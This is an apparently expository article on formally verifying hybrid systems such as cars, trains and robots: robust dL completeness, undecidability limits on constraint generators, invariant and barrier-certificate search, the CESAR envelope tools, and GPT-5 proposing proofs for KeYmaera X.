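The assumption start uses weak inequalities and bounds the initial state and the constants, for example with 3 ≤ b ≤ 5. The inequalities in ctrl and plant have to be strict, so v ≥ 0 would become something like v > −0.01. The driving time and the number of rounds are unlimited.

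By the theorem, every true statement of this kind has a proof in dL that uses no oracle, so the truth of such statements is semi-decidable.

The proof relies on the fact that a robust statement true in one state is also true in all states close enough to it. This makes it possible to remove each difficult part of a formula:

- **Existence claims.** If some real number makes a strict claim true, so does a nearby fraction. A prover can try fractions one by one.
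- **Loops.** For each starting state, some number of rounds is enough to reach the target, and the same number works for all nearby starting states. If the set of starting states is bounded and includes its edges, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, so one number of rounds is enough for every start. The prover can then replace the loop with that many copies of its body.
- **Differential equations.** If the system can reach a target defined by strict inequalities, it can reach a point with some room around it. Euler's method with short enough steps will then also end up inside the target. The prover replaces the equation with a loop of Euler steps that keeps track of an upper bound on its own error, and counts a run as successful only if the whole error range lies inside the target.

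The argument about loops shows why assumptions need weak inequalities. For example, the program (x := 2x)∗ can reach the target x > 1 within four rounds from any start with 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1. If the assumption is 0 < x ≤ 1, every start still reaches the target, but no fixed number of rounds works for all of them, because x can start arbitrarily close to 0. The rule excludes this assumption because 0 < x is a strict inequality. Under the weak version, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, it is false that every start reaches the target, since 0 stays at 0.

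Each of these replacements produces a formula that ranks lower in an ordering without infinite descents, so the process ends. Only real arithmetic without quantifiers remains, which takes singly exponential time to decide in the worst case, compared with doubly exponential time when quantifiers are present.

### What follows for unbounded safety

The completeness theorem does not cover the safety statement for the stop-sign car, init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe, because the statement has a loop inside [ ], the modality for all runs. Replacing x ≤ m with x < m + 0.1 would satisfy the theorem's rule about strict claims but would not remove the loop. The theorem also requires any continuous motion inside [ ] to be bounded in time and space.

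With a loop, an arbitrarily small error can change whether even a strict inequality holds. The formula [(x := 2x)∗] x < 1 is true at x = 0, because x stays at 0, but false for every positive x. The loop can repeat any number of times, so it can magnify any error without limit.

Nor could a better proof system remove the restriction. Let p be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and consider:

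```
[x := 0; y := 0; (x := x + 1  ∪  y := y + 1)∗]  p(x, y)² > 1/2
```

The loop can reach every pair of natural numbers. The value of p(x, y)² is 0 if the pair solves the equation p(x, y) = 0, and at least 1 otherwise, so the formula is true exactly when the equation has no solution in natural numbers. With more variables, formulas of this form can express the same claim for any polynomial equation, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions. Therefore, as with the safety of counter machines, every sound proof system that a machine can run fails to prove some true formulas of this form, even with a margin of 1/2.

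The theorem implies that if a system can robustly reach a bad state, a proof of this exists and a systematic search will find it. The claim being proved includes the starting condition ("there is a permitted start from which the car passes the sign"), so that condition must also use strict inequalities. Failing to find a proof does not show that the system is safe, and the search may never detect a system that is unsafe only in a non-robust way.

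The theorem also covers safety for a fixed number of rounds, because one can write the rounds out without a loop. If the claim is strict, the assumptions are weak and bounded, and each period of motion has limits, every true statement of this kind has a proof. Proving safety for an unlimited number of rounds requires an invariant, which the theorem does not supply.

Even checking that a given J is an invariant does not fit the rules. The formula to check is J → [ctrl; plant] J, so J would need weak inequalities on the left and strict ones on the right. The strict version is false because the plant may run for zero seconds, which leaves a state on the edge of J where it was. Requiring the car to be strictly inside J only at the next decision would not help, because a car that brakes on the edge stays on the edge. The ordinary rules of dL do not have this difficulty.

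Abou El Wafa and Platzer also derive a decidability result. A statement is robustly determined if either it or a strict version of its opposite is true, which excludes borderline cases such as x > 0 at x = 0. A machine can decide such a statement by searching in parallel for a proof of it and a proof of its strict opposite. In the slides for their talk, they specify that all quantifiers and modalities must be bounded. Otherwise the opposite of a reachability statement could be an unbounded safety statement, for which the theorem does not guarantee a proof. They also note that it is generally difficult to know whether a statement is robustly determined.

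The approaches in this section limit different things:

| Approach | Time | Number of jumps | State space | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes of runs | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Confirm that a mode is reachable, but not always that it is unreachable |
| Noise in the motion | Unlimited | Unlimited | Bounded | Confirm the safety of every robustly safe system |
| δ-decisions in dReach | At most M per mode | At most k | Bounded | Always return "safe" or "δ-unsafe" |
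| Robust dL | Unlimited for reachability | Unlimited for reachability | Bounded ranges for initial states and constants | Prove every true reachability statement of the permitted form |

Only the approach in the second row can confirm safety for unlimited time without a given invariant, and only for systems that stay safe under some noise. Abou El Wafa and Platzer list robust safety statements and an implementation of their proof search in KeYmaera X as future work.

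## What undecidability rules out for a constraint generator

An engineer who wants to put a learning controller into a car needs more than a yes or no about safety. The controller needs a state-action constraint, and the engineer would like a tool that derives one from any model. Ideally, such a constraint generator would have four properties:

1. It accepts every model in some broad class for which reachability is undecidable.
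2. It always halts.
3. A computer can evaluate its output. Given a state and a proposed action, the computer can work out whether the constraint allows the action.
4. Its output is exact. The constraint allows an action if and only if some way of choosing all later actions keeps the system safe.

No tool can have all four. Suppose the automaton that simulates a two-counter machine has the mode for "halt" as its unsafe mode, and the controller's only action is "continue". Then "continue" is safe in the starting state exactly when the automaton never reaches the unsafe mode. If the tool's constraint for this model allows "continue" in the starting state, the machine runs forever, and if not, the machine halts. Generating the constraint and evaluating it both finish, so together they would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

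One can use the same model to show that no algorithm can decide whether a safe controller exists. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) notes that both questions are undecidable even for linear hybrid automata, whose rates of change only have to satisfy fixed linear inequalities. Researchers have nevertheless built useful tools for these automata.

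### Tools that lack one of the properties

Every working tool lacks at least one of the four properties. Exactness has two halves, which the table lists separately.

| Property the tool lacks | Kind of tool | What the user has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every model | Restricted model class | The tool rejects some models |
| Always halts | Tool that may time out | Some runs end without a constraint |
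| Output can be evaluated | Exact definition | No controller can check it |
| Allows every safe action | Cautious tool | The constraint forbids some safe actions |
| Allows only safe actions | Approximating tool | The constraint may allow an unsafe action |

**Restricted model classes.** Doyen and colleagues explain that algorithms can check whether a timed automaton is safe, and can also find a safe controller for it by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The tool Uppaal Tiga does this. Reachability is also decidable for certain linear differential equations if the jumps and the continuous motion are completely independent of each other. A car does not meet this condition, because its speed carries over when the pedal changes.

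*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of *CESAR* to a much wider range of models. For each loop, its algorithm proposes candidate invariants one at a time until one passes the necessary checks. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find such an invariant, so it may time out.

**Exact definitions.** A program can immediately write down the game formula for the largest envelope of any model. But as Kabra and colleagues point out in *CESAR*, a controller could use this formula only by solving a game while the system runs, and no algorithm can do that for every model. Both of their tools therefore output only polynomial comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check quickly.

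*CESAR* labels a constraint "optimal" if it can show that no more permissive one exists, and otherwise gives it a weaker label, such as "sound". To show optimality, it also looks for states from which the environment can force an accident. If these states and the invariant together cover all possible states, the invariant cannot be enlarged. Kabra and colleagues established optimality for six of their eight benchmark problems. The other two, a parachutist and a robot moving along curves, have differential equations without polynomial solutions.

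Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) say in *Uppaal Coshy* that they use simulation because reachability is undecidable. Their tool divides the state space into cells and simulates each action from a few points in each cell. If none of these runs reaches an unsafe state, the tool treats the action as safe throughout the cell, although a run from an untested point might still reach one. More simulations make this mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

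An approximating tool cannot guarantee a limit on its error for every model either. Suppose we add a new first mode to the counter-machine automaton, where the variables may have any values and the only action jumps to the old starting state. The action is then safe either everywhere in the new mode or nowhere in it, so the safe set has no edge there. A tool that made mistakes only within a millimetre of the edge would therefore make none in this mode, and so would solve the halting problem. Doyen and colleagues likewise warn that even approximate answers are undecidable without further assumptions about the automata, such as robustness.

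### A constraint that forbids everything

A tool could ignore its input and output a constraint that forbids every action in every state. It would accept every model, always halt and never allow an unsafe action. Kabra and colleagues mention this trivial solution, whose invariant is the empty set. It is useless because its guarantee covers no state from which the car could start.

Sound constraints therefore always exist and are easy to generate, but undecidability limits how permissive they can be. The self-referential argument about proof systems also applies to any sound tool that accepts the counter-machine automata and produces constraints that a computer can evaluate. Let P be a program that runs the tool on the automaton simulating P, halts if the constraint allows "continue" in the starting state, and otherwise runs forever.

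A sound tool must either forbid "continue" or never finish, since otherwise the automaton would reach the unsafe mode. In both cases P runs forever, so the automaton is safe, but the tool fails to establish this.

Adding this automaton to the tool as a special case gives a more permissive sound tool, but the new tool has its own program P. Every sound tool can therefore be improved in the same way, so none is the best. This argument does not limit how well a tool can perform on cars.

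### Safe sets that polynomials cannot describe

Restricting the output to polynomial comparisons creates a second obstacle. Even when a system is easy to analyse, its exact set of safe states may have no finite description in real arithmetic.

Adding air resistance to the stop-sign car is enough. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so a braking car slows down according to v′ = −b − cv², where c depends on the car's shape and weight. The distance it needs to stop now involves a logarithm, and the car is safe exactly when

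```
m − x  ≥  (1/2c) · ln(1 + cv²/b)
```

No combination of polynomial comparisons describes this set. The edge of a set defined by polynomials is made of pieces of polynomial curves. On such a curve, as v increases, the distance either approaches a fixed value or eventually grows like some power of v. The logarithm does neither, because it grows without limit but more slowly than any positive power. Adding quantifiers doesn't help, since quantifier elimination would remove them and leave only polynomial comparisons.

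For the car, this costs very little. With c = 0.0003 per metre, which is roughly right for a family car, and b = 4, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 49.26 metres to stop. The old condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) requires 50 metres. It remains an invariant under braking, because drag only helps, and it gives away 74 centimetres. A slightly longer polynomial is more accurate:

```
v²  ≤  2b(m − x) + 2bc(m − x)²
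```

This condition is also an invariant under braking and gives away less than a centimetre at that speed.

A tool could instead allow logarithms and exponentials in its output. These are easy to evaluate in a moving car, but they make the constraint harder to prove correct because Tarski's algorithm does not cover them. *Invariants for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (Almagor, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2020) describes the decidability of real arithmetic with the exponential function as an open question. This arithmetic is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

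Oscillations can make the safe set impossible to describe even in this richer language. For example, a weight on a spring with friction might move according to x′ = v, v′ = −x − 0.22v, losing about half its amplitude in each cycle. A hook catches the weight if it ever stops, even for an instant, between 0.9 and 1.1 centimetres to the right of the centre. If we pull the weight to the right and let go, we must avoid starting between 0.9 and 1.1 centimetres, between about 1.8 and 2.2, between about 3.6 and 4.4, and so on without end. A formula built from polynomials and exponentials can only divide a line into finitely many intervals and points, so it cannot describe this safe set.

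A safety proof needs only an invariant inside the safe set, and the spring has a simple one. Friction can only reduce x² + v², so a weight that starts with x² + v² < 0.81 never reaches the hook. This condition excludes many larger swings that would also be safe.

Some safe systems have no polynomial invariant that proves them safe. Suppose a point starts at (1, 0) on the unit circle and moves at each step from (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), which turns it by about 53.13 degrees. If (−1, 0) is the only unsafe state, the system is safe, because the point never lands exactly there. But the point visits every arc of the circle, however short, so a polynomial invariant can leave out only finitely many points of the circle. An invariant that leaves out (−1, 0) must also leave out every point that would reach it after some number of steps, and there are infinitely many of these.

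A margin removes this difficulty for systems that apply the same linear map at every step, as the point on the circle does. Suppose polynomial comparisons define the unsafe set and a bounded set of starting states. *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of the Real Numbers* (2024) shows that if the system stays safe even when every starting state may shift by some ε > 0, then a polynomial invariant proves it safe.

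### One system and a whole class

If safety is undecidable for a class of systems, no single program can correctly answer "is it safe?" for every system in the class. A particular car in that class may still be verifiable. Undecidability does not apply to a single system, because the question then has one fixed answer, and either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Platzer reported in 2012 that a version of the dL rules designed for automation had automatically verified models of trains, cars and aircraft, although the same rules cannot prove every true statement about hybrid systems.

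A single system can still be extremely hard to verify. For example, a hybrid automaton can simulate the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving that automaton safe means proving the theorem.

The opposite mistake is to expect a tool that succeeds on a set of benchmarks to succeed on the next model. Kabra and colleagues compared their 2025 tool with *CESAR* and with NYCS, a tool that derives envelopes for hybrid automata:

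| Problems solved | *CESAR* | NYCS | 2025 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CESAR*'s own benchmarks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| New control problems | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadcopter among obstacles | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

*CESAR* solved all of its own benchmarks but none of the other problems. It requires models of a fixed form, in which the controller acts at least once in every period of a given length. One of the new problems instead requires finding the moment when a train's controller must intervene. NYCS needs a concrete number for every constant, whereas the problems in the first two rows contain symbols such as A and b.

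A tool that solves one problem may fail on a very similar one. In the 25 quadcopter problems, the quadcopter always flies forward and chooses between climbing and descending, and it cannot switch for a second after each choice. The problems differ only in the randomly generated layout of the obstacles, yet the 2025 tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the other eight.

### Undecidability and computational cost

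The 2025 tool had 20 minutes for each quadcopter problem and failed on eight of the 25. NYCS solved all 25, so those failures do not show that no algorithm could solve the problems. A faster computer or a better algorithm can help when a problem takes too long to compute, but the only way around undecidability is to give up one of the four properties.

A computation is often too large for a tool to finish even when every individual step is decidable. For linear hybrid automata, a computer can calculate exactly which states the system can reach within one mode. Doyen and colleagues describe how tools store this set as a polyhedron, represented by either its faces or its corners. Some operations are efficient only with faces and others only with corners, so the tool must convert between the two. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so with 20 variables it has 40 faces and more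 than a million corners.

For tools that rely on quantifier elimination, the computation required also affects which problems researchers choose as tests. Kabra and colleagues picked examples with interesting control decisions and fairly simple motion, because the computer algebra could not have handled complicated motion. Their tool solved the five new problems in between 21 and 233 seconds, but these times are a poor guide to how well it would handle a detailed model of an aircraft.

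## Searching for invariants, proofs and control envelopes

Tools that prove safety or derive constraints mostly guess an invariant, check it, and try another if the check fails. This works because the check is decidable, even for differential equations that nobody can solve, though finding a set worth checking is hard. *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Liu, Zhan and Zhao, 2011) gives an algorithm that decides, for any polynomial differential equation and any set described by polynomial comparisons, whether the set is an invariant.

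In principle, a program could list all polynomial formulas, check each one, and stop at the first invariant that contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. It would run forever on a system that has no such invariant, and would take impractically long on most systems that have one. Practical methods try to reach a good candidate sooner.

### How the check works

A moving point can leave a set only across its edge. If the set consists of the states with p ≥ 0, the algorithm checks whether the motion takes p below zero from any state with p = 0. It can calculate the rate of change of p, which is also a polynomial, from the differential equation without solving it. Where the rate is positive, the point moves inwards, and where it is negative, the point leaves. Where the rate is zero, the algorithm calculates the rate of change of the rate, and so on, until it reaches a nonzero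 value, whose sign shows in the same way whether the point leaves.

Checking only that the first rate is never negative on the edge is not enough to show that a set is invariant. Suppose that x grows at rate 1 and p is −x³, so that the set consists of all x ≤ 0. The successive rates of p are −3x², −6x and −6. At the edge, x = 0, the first rate is zero, so the set passes this check, although x leaves it at once. The second rate is also zero there, and only the third, −6, shows that p becomes negative. According to Liu and colleagues, some early methods for generating invariants were unsound when the motion on the edge did not point strictly inwards.

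The list of rates is infinite, so the algorithm needs a point at which it can stop. A theorem of David Hilbert's implies that some rate is eventually a sum of earlier polynomials in the list, each multiplied by some polynomial. Liu and colleagues prove that every later rate is then such a sum too. If all the polynomials up to that point are zero in some state, all the later ones are zero as well, and p stays at zero. This leaves finitely many conditions on the states at the edge, and Tarski's algorithm can decide them.

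Platzer and Tan (2018), in *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, use an example that is small enough to check by hand:

```
u′ = −v + (u/4)(1 − u² − v²)
v′ =  u + (v/4)(1 − u² − v²)
```

A point that follows these equations circles the origin and, unless it starts exactly there, spirals towards the circle of radius 1. To check whether the disc u² + v² ≤ 1 is an invariant, let p = 1 − u² − v². Its rate of change is −2uu′ − 2vv′. The terms with uv cancel, which leaves

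```
p′ = −½(u² + v²) · p
```

On the edge, p is zero. Its rate is a multiple of p, so that rate and all later ones are also zero there, and the list of rates can end here. A point on the circle therefore stays on it, and the disc is an invariant.

The disc without its edge, p > 0, is also an invariant, but the proof takes more thought. Inside the disc p keeps shrinking, so one cannot argue that it never decreases. Platzer and Tan add an extra variable y, a differential ghost, which exists only for the sake of the proof. It starts at 1/p and grows at rate ½(u² + v²)y, which exactly offsets the decline of p. For a point that starts at (1/8, 1/8), the values are:

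| Time | p | y | p · y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.969 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 5.79 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0014 | 711.5 | 1 |

If p ever reached zero while y was finite, the product would be zero instead of 1. And y can't become infinite in finite time, because its equation is linear in y.

Platzer and Tan prove that, with a few such rules, dL can prove or refute every claim that a polynomial set is an invariant of a polynomial differential equation. Algorithms for this already existed, but the dL version produces a proof that a theorem prover can check from a short list of axioms. *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2020) extends the result to equations and invariants with exponentials, sines and cosines. The rules still reduce every such question to arithmetic, but arithmetic with sines and cosines is undecidable.

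A hybrid system needs an invariant for each mode, and every jump must lead from the invariant of one mode into that of the next. If the jumps are polynomial, Tarski's algorithm can also decide this condition. Checking a proposed invariant is therefore decidable for the whole system, including the loop.

### Templates

One way to search for an invariant is to fix its form and leave its coefficients unknown. The conditions for an invariant then become a formula over the state variables and the coefficients. Quantifier elimination removes the state variables, leaving a formula that is true for exactly those coefficients that yield an invariant.

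Liu and colleagues try this on the system x′ = −2y, y′ = x², which may run only while x ≤ −y². It starts at (−1, 0.5) or (−0.5, −0.6). Their template is a·y(x − y) ≥ 0, with one unknown, a. At the two starting points y(x − y) equals −0.75 and −0.06, so a cannot be positive. Quantifier elimination confirms that every a ≤ 0 satisfies all the conditions. Choosing a = −1 gives the invariant y(y − x) ≥ 0. (Choosing a = 0 also works, but the resulting set contains every state and so proves nothing.)

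This method finds an invariant of the chosen shape whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the user can rule out that shape and try a larger template. Larger templates can make the search much slower, however. A general polynomial of degree 2 in two variables has 6 coefficients, but one of degree 4 in six variables has 210. Quantifier elimination treats every unknown coefficient as another variable, and its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Liu and colleagues therefore advise choosing a few terms in advance.

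### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a polynomial that is positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one, and whose value can cross zero only from negative to positive as the system runs. A run from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to cross from positive to negative, so no such run exists.

In the spiral system above, Platzer and Tan also consider the region u² ≤ v² + 9/2, whose invariance they say needs a careful proof. Let q = v² + 9/2 − u². On the edge of the region, where u² = v² + 9/2, the rate of change of q simplifies to 4uv + 4.5v² + 7.875. The term 4uv can be negative, so it isn't obvious that the sum is always positive. But on the edge one can rewrite it as

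```
q′ = 1.6(u + 1.25v)² + 0.4v² + 0.675
```

Squares are never negative, so q′ is at least 0.675 everywhere on the edge. The motion there points strictly inwards, so the region is an invariant. Anyone can verify this by multiplying out the brackets.

A computer can search for the squares and the coefficients of the certificate at the same time using semidefinite programming, a well-developed form of numerical optimisation. This method is efficient and can handle hundreds of coefficients, so it allows larger templates than quantifier elimination does. But it can miss certificates, because some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative and yet are not sums of squares.

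To keep the problem easy to solve, tools also usually impose the condition on the rate everywhere, and not just on the edge. For a certificate p, they might require p′ ≥ g·p for a polynomial g chosen in advance. The spiral system satisfies this for the disc with g = −½(u² + v²), but a user who picked the wrong g would find nothing. Optimisation software also rounds its results, so a proposed certificate may narrowly fail. Checking the candidate exactly afterwards removes this risk. (Control barrier functions extend the idea to systems in which a controller chooses an input.)

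### Pegasus and the theorem-proving competition

KeYmaera X gets many of its invariants for differential equations from a separate program called Pegasus, which combines several search methods. One method looks for Darboux polynomials, whose rate of change is a multiple of the polynomial itself, such as p in the spiral system. Kabra and colleagues show *CESAR* using Pegasus this way for its parachutist problem.

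A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose a body falls at speed w, with w′ = g − rw², where g is gravity and r measures air resistance. Its terminal speed is c = √(g/r). The rate of change of c − w is −r(c + w)(c − w), a multiple of c − w. By the same argument as for the open disc, a body falling more slowly than c never reaches c. The proof doesn't use the exact formula for speed over time, which involves hyperbolic functions.

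In the automatic mode of the theorem-proving competition, KeYmaera X has to find every invariant itself. Its success rate on nonlinear differential equations in this mode rose from 42 per cent in 2025 to 60 per cent in 2026. Mitsch and colleagues report that the successful proofs in 2026 took 1.7 seconds on average and at most 34.9 seconds. KeYmaera X proved two of the three statements about hybrid games automatically and all three with a script, as in 2025.

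Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test setup rather than better invariant search. Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, ran the earlier tests on a different computer and used only the Wolfram Engine for arithmetic. The 2026 tests also used the solver Z3, and a new setup could select the arithmetic solver separately for each example. The developers of HHLPy found that Z3 handles complicated combinations of "and" and "or" better, while the Wolfram Engine is better with decimals and quantifiers. Meanwhile, the number of proofs that worked from a script fell from 107 to 101.

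### Neural certificates

A neural network can replace the polynomial in a barrier certificate. Training penalises the network at sample states where its output has the wrong sign or changes in the wrong direction. This requires no guess about the shape of the formula, but good results on the samples don't prove that the network meets these conditions at the states between them.

A solver therefore searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the training program adds that state to the samples and adjusts the network, and the solver searches again. If the solver shows that no violation exists, the network is a valid certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

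The difficulty of checking the certificate depends on the type of network. A piecewise-linear network stays within decidable arithmetic, at least if the system is polynomial, but it has a great many pieces. A smooth network usually contains exponentials, so one would use a solver like the one behind dReach. Because such a solver may raise false alarms, the certificate has to satisfy its conditions with some margin. In both cases the work grows quickly with the size of the network, so small networks are preferable.

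### How *CESAR* derives a constraint

The most permissive constraint requires the largest invariant, whose game formula contains a loop. *CESAR* avoids the loop by making the game harder for the controller. Any state from which the controller wins the harder game is also a winning state of the original, so the resulting invariant is safe, though it may be smaller than necessary.

In the simplest of these games, the controller must choose one action and keep it forever. This removes the loop, and J is the solution for the stop-sign car. Kabra and colleagues then allow the controller to switch once before it settles on a final action, then twice, and so on, which they call bounded unrolling. The controller chooses in advance when to switch next, but its chance to switch may come up to ε seconds late because decisions can be up to ε seconds apart.

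In one of their examples, a robot in a corridor can only move left or down, at a fixed speed, and cannot stop. It comes from the right and must turn down at a corner, beyond which the corridor continues into a dead end. Suppose the corridor is 2 metres wide, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and its decisions are at most 1.5 seconds apart.

If the robot may never switch, it is safe only in the part of the corridor that leads down. With one switch, the part to the right is also safe. For example, a robot 10 metres to the right of the centre of the corner can plan to turn after 9.25 seconds. It will be able to turn at some point between 9.25 and 10.75 seconds, when it is within 75 centimetres of the centre and so inside the opening, which extends 1 metre to either side. If decisions could be 2.5 seconds apart, the robot might pass the whole opening without a chance to turn. *CESAR* derives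 the general condition that the robot must travel less than the width of the corridor between decisions.

The constraint on actions follows from this set. With these numbers, the robot may go left only if it is more than half a metre to the right of the centre, so that it can still turn at the next decision. It may go down once it has reached the opening, or earlier if it is more than 1.5 metres from the lower wall.

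A second switch adds no further safe states. Kabra and colleagues prove that once an additional switch adds nothing, more switches won't either, so *CESAR* can stop. It labels such a result "ω-optimal", meaning that no strategy with finitely many switches does better. A strategy that never stops switching might still do better, and they give the example of a car that has to drive around a circular track at constant speed and so can never settle on one action.

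To call a result fully optimal, *CESAR* must show that the environment can force an accident from every state outside the invariant. Unrolling helps here too, but each step adds only states that are at most one decision interval further from the accident. Many steps may be needed, because an accident can become unavoidable for a fast car long before it reaches the sign.

Kabra and colleagues therefore look for an action that is always at least as good as the others. They take two copies of the system, one that always uses this action and one that may use any, and choose a numerical measure of a state's safety. They must then show that if the first copy starts at least as safe as the second, it stays at least as safe. For the stop-sign car, a natural measure is the remaining road minus the braking distance. Full braking leaves this unchanged and acceleration reduces it, which confirms that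 J is optimal.

The table shows how long *CESAR* took to derive a constraint for each of its benchmark problems, and how long KeYmaera X then took to prove the constraint correct:

| Problem | Derivation (s) | Proof in KeYmaera X (s) | Needs switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 | 9 | No |
| Sled | 20 | 8 | No |
| Intersection | 49 | 44 | No |
| Parachute | 46 | 8 | No |
| Robot moving along curves | 26 | 9 | No |
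| Coolant | 49 | 20 | Yes |
| Corridor | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | Yes |

The power station needs to be able to switch modes twice. It has to meet a quota but can never give out more power than it has produced, so it may have to charge, then deliver, then charge again. The constraints were derived automatically, but Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand.

### Subvalue maps for hybrid games

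The 2025 extension of *CESAR* by Kabra and colleagues accepts any game that differential game logic can express, including games with nested loops and opponents that make their own choices. It produces a subvalue map, which assigns to each point in the program a set of states from which the controller can still win. A controller obeys the map if each of its choices leads to a state in the set for the next point.

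Their introductory example is a game in which the controller has to keep x positive. In each round it has two options. Under option A, it adds a to the speed v as many times as it likes, including zero. Under option B, it subtracts 1 from v and then sets a to any value. After that, the environment lets x change at rate v for as long as it wants and decides whether there will be another round. The map is:

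| Point in the program | Winning states |
|---|---|
| Before x changes | x > 0 and v ≥ 0 |
| Before option B | x > 0 and v ≥ 1 |
| Before option A | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| Before the choice between A and B | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |

The algorithm works backwards from the goal. Just before x changes, v must not be negative, or the environment could wait until x reaches zero. Option B lowers v by 1, so v must be at least 1 before the controller chooses it. Option A lets the controller add a to v repeatedly, so v can start negative if a is positive. For example, if v is −3 and a is 2, the controller may choose A but not B, and must add a at least twice.

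For a loop, the algorithm has to guess, because it needs the winning states at the start of a round before it has worked out the round. It guesses by rewriting the game into a simpler one. For example, it replaces "add a as many times as you like" with "choose a number n ≥ 0 and add n times a". Here n can be a fraction, which the original game does not allow, so the rewriting alone does not prove the guess correct. The algorithm therefore calculates the map for the body of the loop and checks whether the guess is consistent with it.

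A correct map can also leave the controller with no option to choose. Suppose x is 1 and both v and a are 0. The controller wins with option A by adding nothing and loses with option B. If the map marked option A as never winning, each entry would still list only winning states, but the controller could choose neither option. Kabra and colleagues call a map inductive if this cannot happen, and their algorithm produces only inductive maps.

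The more general language makes some new problems possible. In one, a vehicle has to keep changing direction forever, which no finite number of unrollings covers. In another, a train's controller chooses when to intervene. The model requires at least one second to pass in each round, because otherwise the controller could "win" by intervening infinitely often within a single second, so that the train never gets anywhere.

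### Language models that propose proofs

Search methods like these work through strategies that somebody programmed in advance. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, instead asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to find the proofs. They wrote five case studies that KeYmaera X could not prove automatically:

- **Predators and prey.** A forest department has to keep two populations above their minimums.
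- **Train.** A train with rolling resistance and slowly building air brakes has to stop in time.
- **Chemical reactor.** The temperature must stay below a limit, whatever the controller does.
- **Coolant system.** A power plant has to absorb enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant.
- **Oscillators.** The positions of two coupled oscillators must never add up to more than a given bound.

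GPT-5 first analyses the game, including which player controls which choices. It then writes a tactic, a script of proof rules for KeYmaera X to apply. KeYmaera X runs the tactic and returns either a finished proof or a message about where the proof got stuck. If it got stuck, GPT-5 summarises the findings so far and suggests what to do next, and this summary goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The prompts also contain a guide to the tactic language, for which few examples exist online. Apart from the problem itself, the prompts are the same for all five case studies.

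The summaries made a large difference. Kabra and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-5 saw the full list of earlier tactics and their results instead:

| Method | Case studies proved |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X's own automation | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with the full history | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with summaries | 5 of 5 |

With the full history, only the proofs for the reactor and the oscillators succeeded. Five problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the same team designed both the problems and the method.

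Each case study had a budget of $24, split between two sets of four parallel runs. A set ended when one of its runs found a proof or when the four together had spent $12. After that, the reasoning tended to go off course. Nine of the ten sets found a proof. The exception was the first set for predators and prey, which spent its $12 in 93 minutes. The second set found a proof in less than half an hour for $3.60. A human expert had taken three days to prove the coolant system safe, while the first set of runs on that system took 47 minutes and cost $6.90.

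#### The forest department

In the predator and prey model, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

```
x′ = ax − bxy
y′ = dxy − gy
```

Prey multiply at rate a and predators die at rate g, while b and d describe the effect of hunting. From time to time the department can add animals of either species, but it can't remove any, and it doesn't know when its next chance will come. The task is to prove that it can keep both populations above their minimums forever. A similar problem in another category of the 2025 competition covered only 3.64 units of time.

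The proof uses the equilibrium of the system. If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates are zero, so the populations stay constant however long the department has to wait. For example, with a = 1, b = 0.1, d = 0.02 and g = 0.5, the equilibrium is 25 prey and 10 predators. A department that finds 20 prey and 8 predators adds 5 prey and 2 predators. This works as long as neither population starts above its equilibrium and the equilibrium lies above the minimums.

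GPT-5 turned this into a 49-line script. It had to supply the number of animals to add and a loop invariant stating that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium. It also had to choose a rule for the differential equation. The most common rule does not apply directly, so GPT-5 used a rarer one that relies on the same list of successive rates as the decidability result for invariants.

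The strategy used in this proof is correct in the model, so the claim is true, but the strategy would not be robust to small errors in a real forest. If the department miscounts by a single animal, the populations start to cycle around the equilibrium. When the department can next act, one population may be above its equilibrium level, and the department has no way to reduce it.

#### Deriving envelopes

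Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to derive control envelopes for the same five problems, with some of the starting conditions removed. Like the 2025 tool, the program works backwards through the game. It calculates the easy entries of the subvalue map itself and prompts GPT-5 for the others, such as those for loops and differential equations. Z3 or KeYmaera X checks every guess. When a check fails, GPT-5 chooses between looking for a better proof and revising an earlier guess.

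The new program solved four of these problems, with a budget of 10 dollars for each, while the 2025 tool solved none. The table shows the cost of each set of runs in dollars. A set that reached its limit found nothing.

| Case study | Proof, first set (limit 12) | Proof, second set (limit 12) | Envelope (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 12.00 | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| Train | 7.00 | 5.20 | 5.50 |
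| Chemical reactor | 2.00 | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| Coolant system | 6.90 | 5.80 | 10.00 |
| Oscillators | 3.30 | 5.50 | 0.70 |

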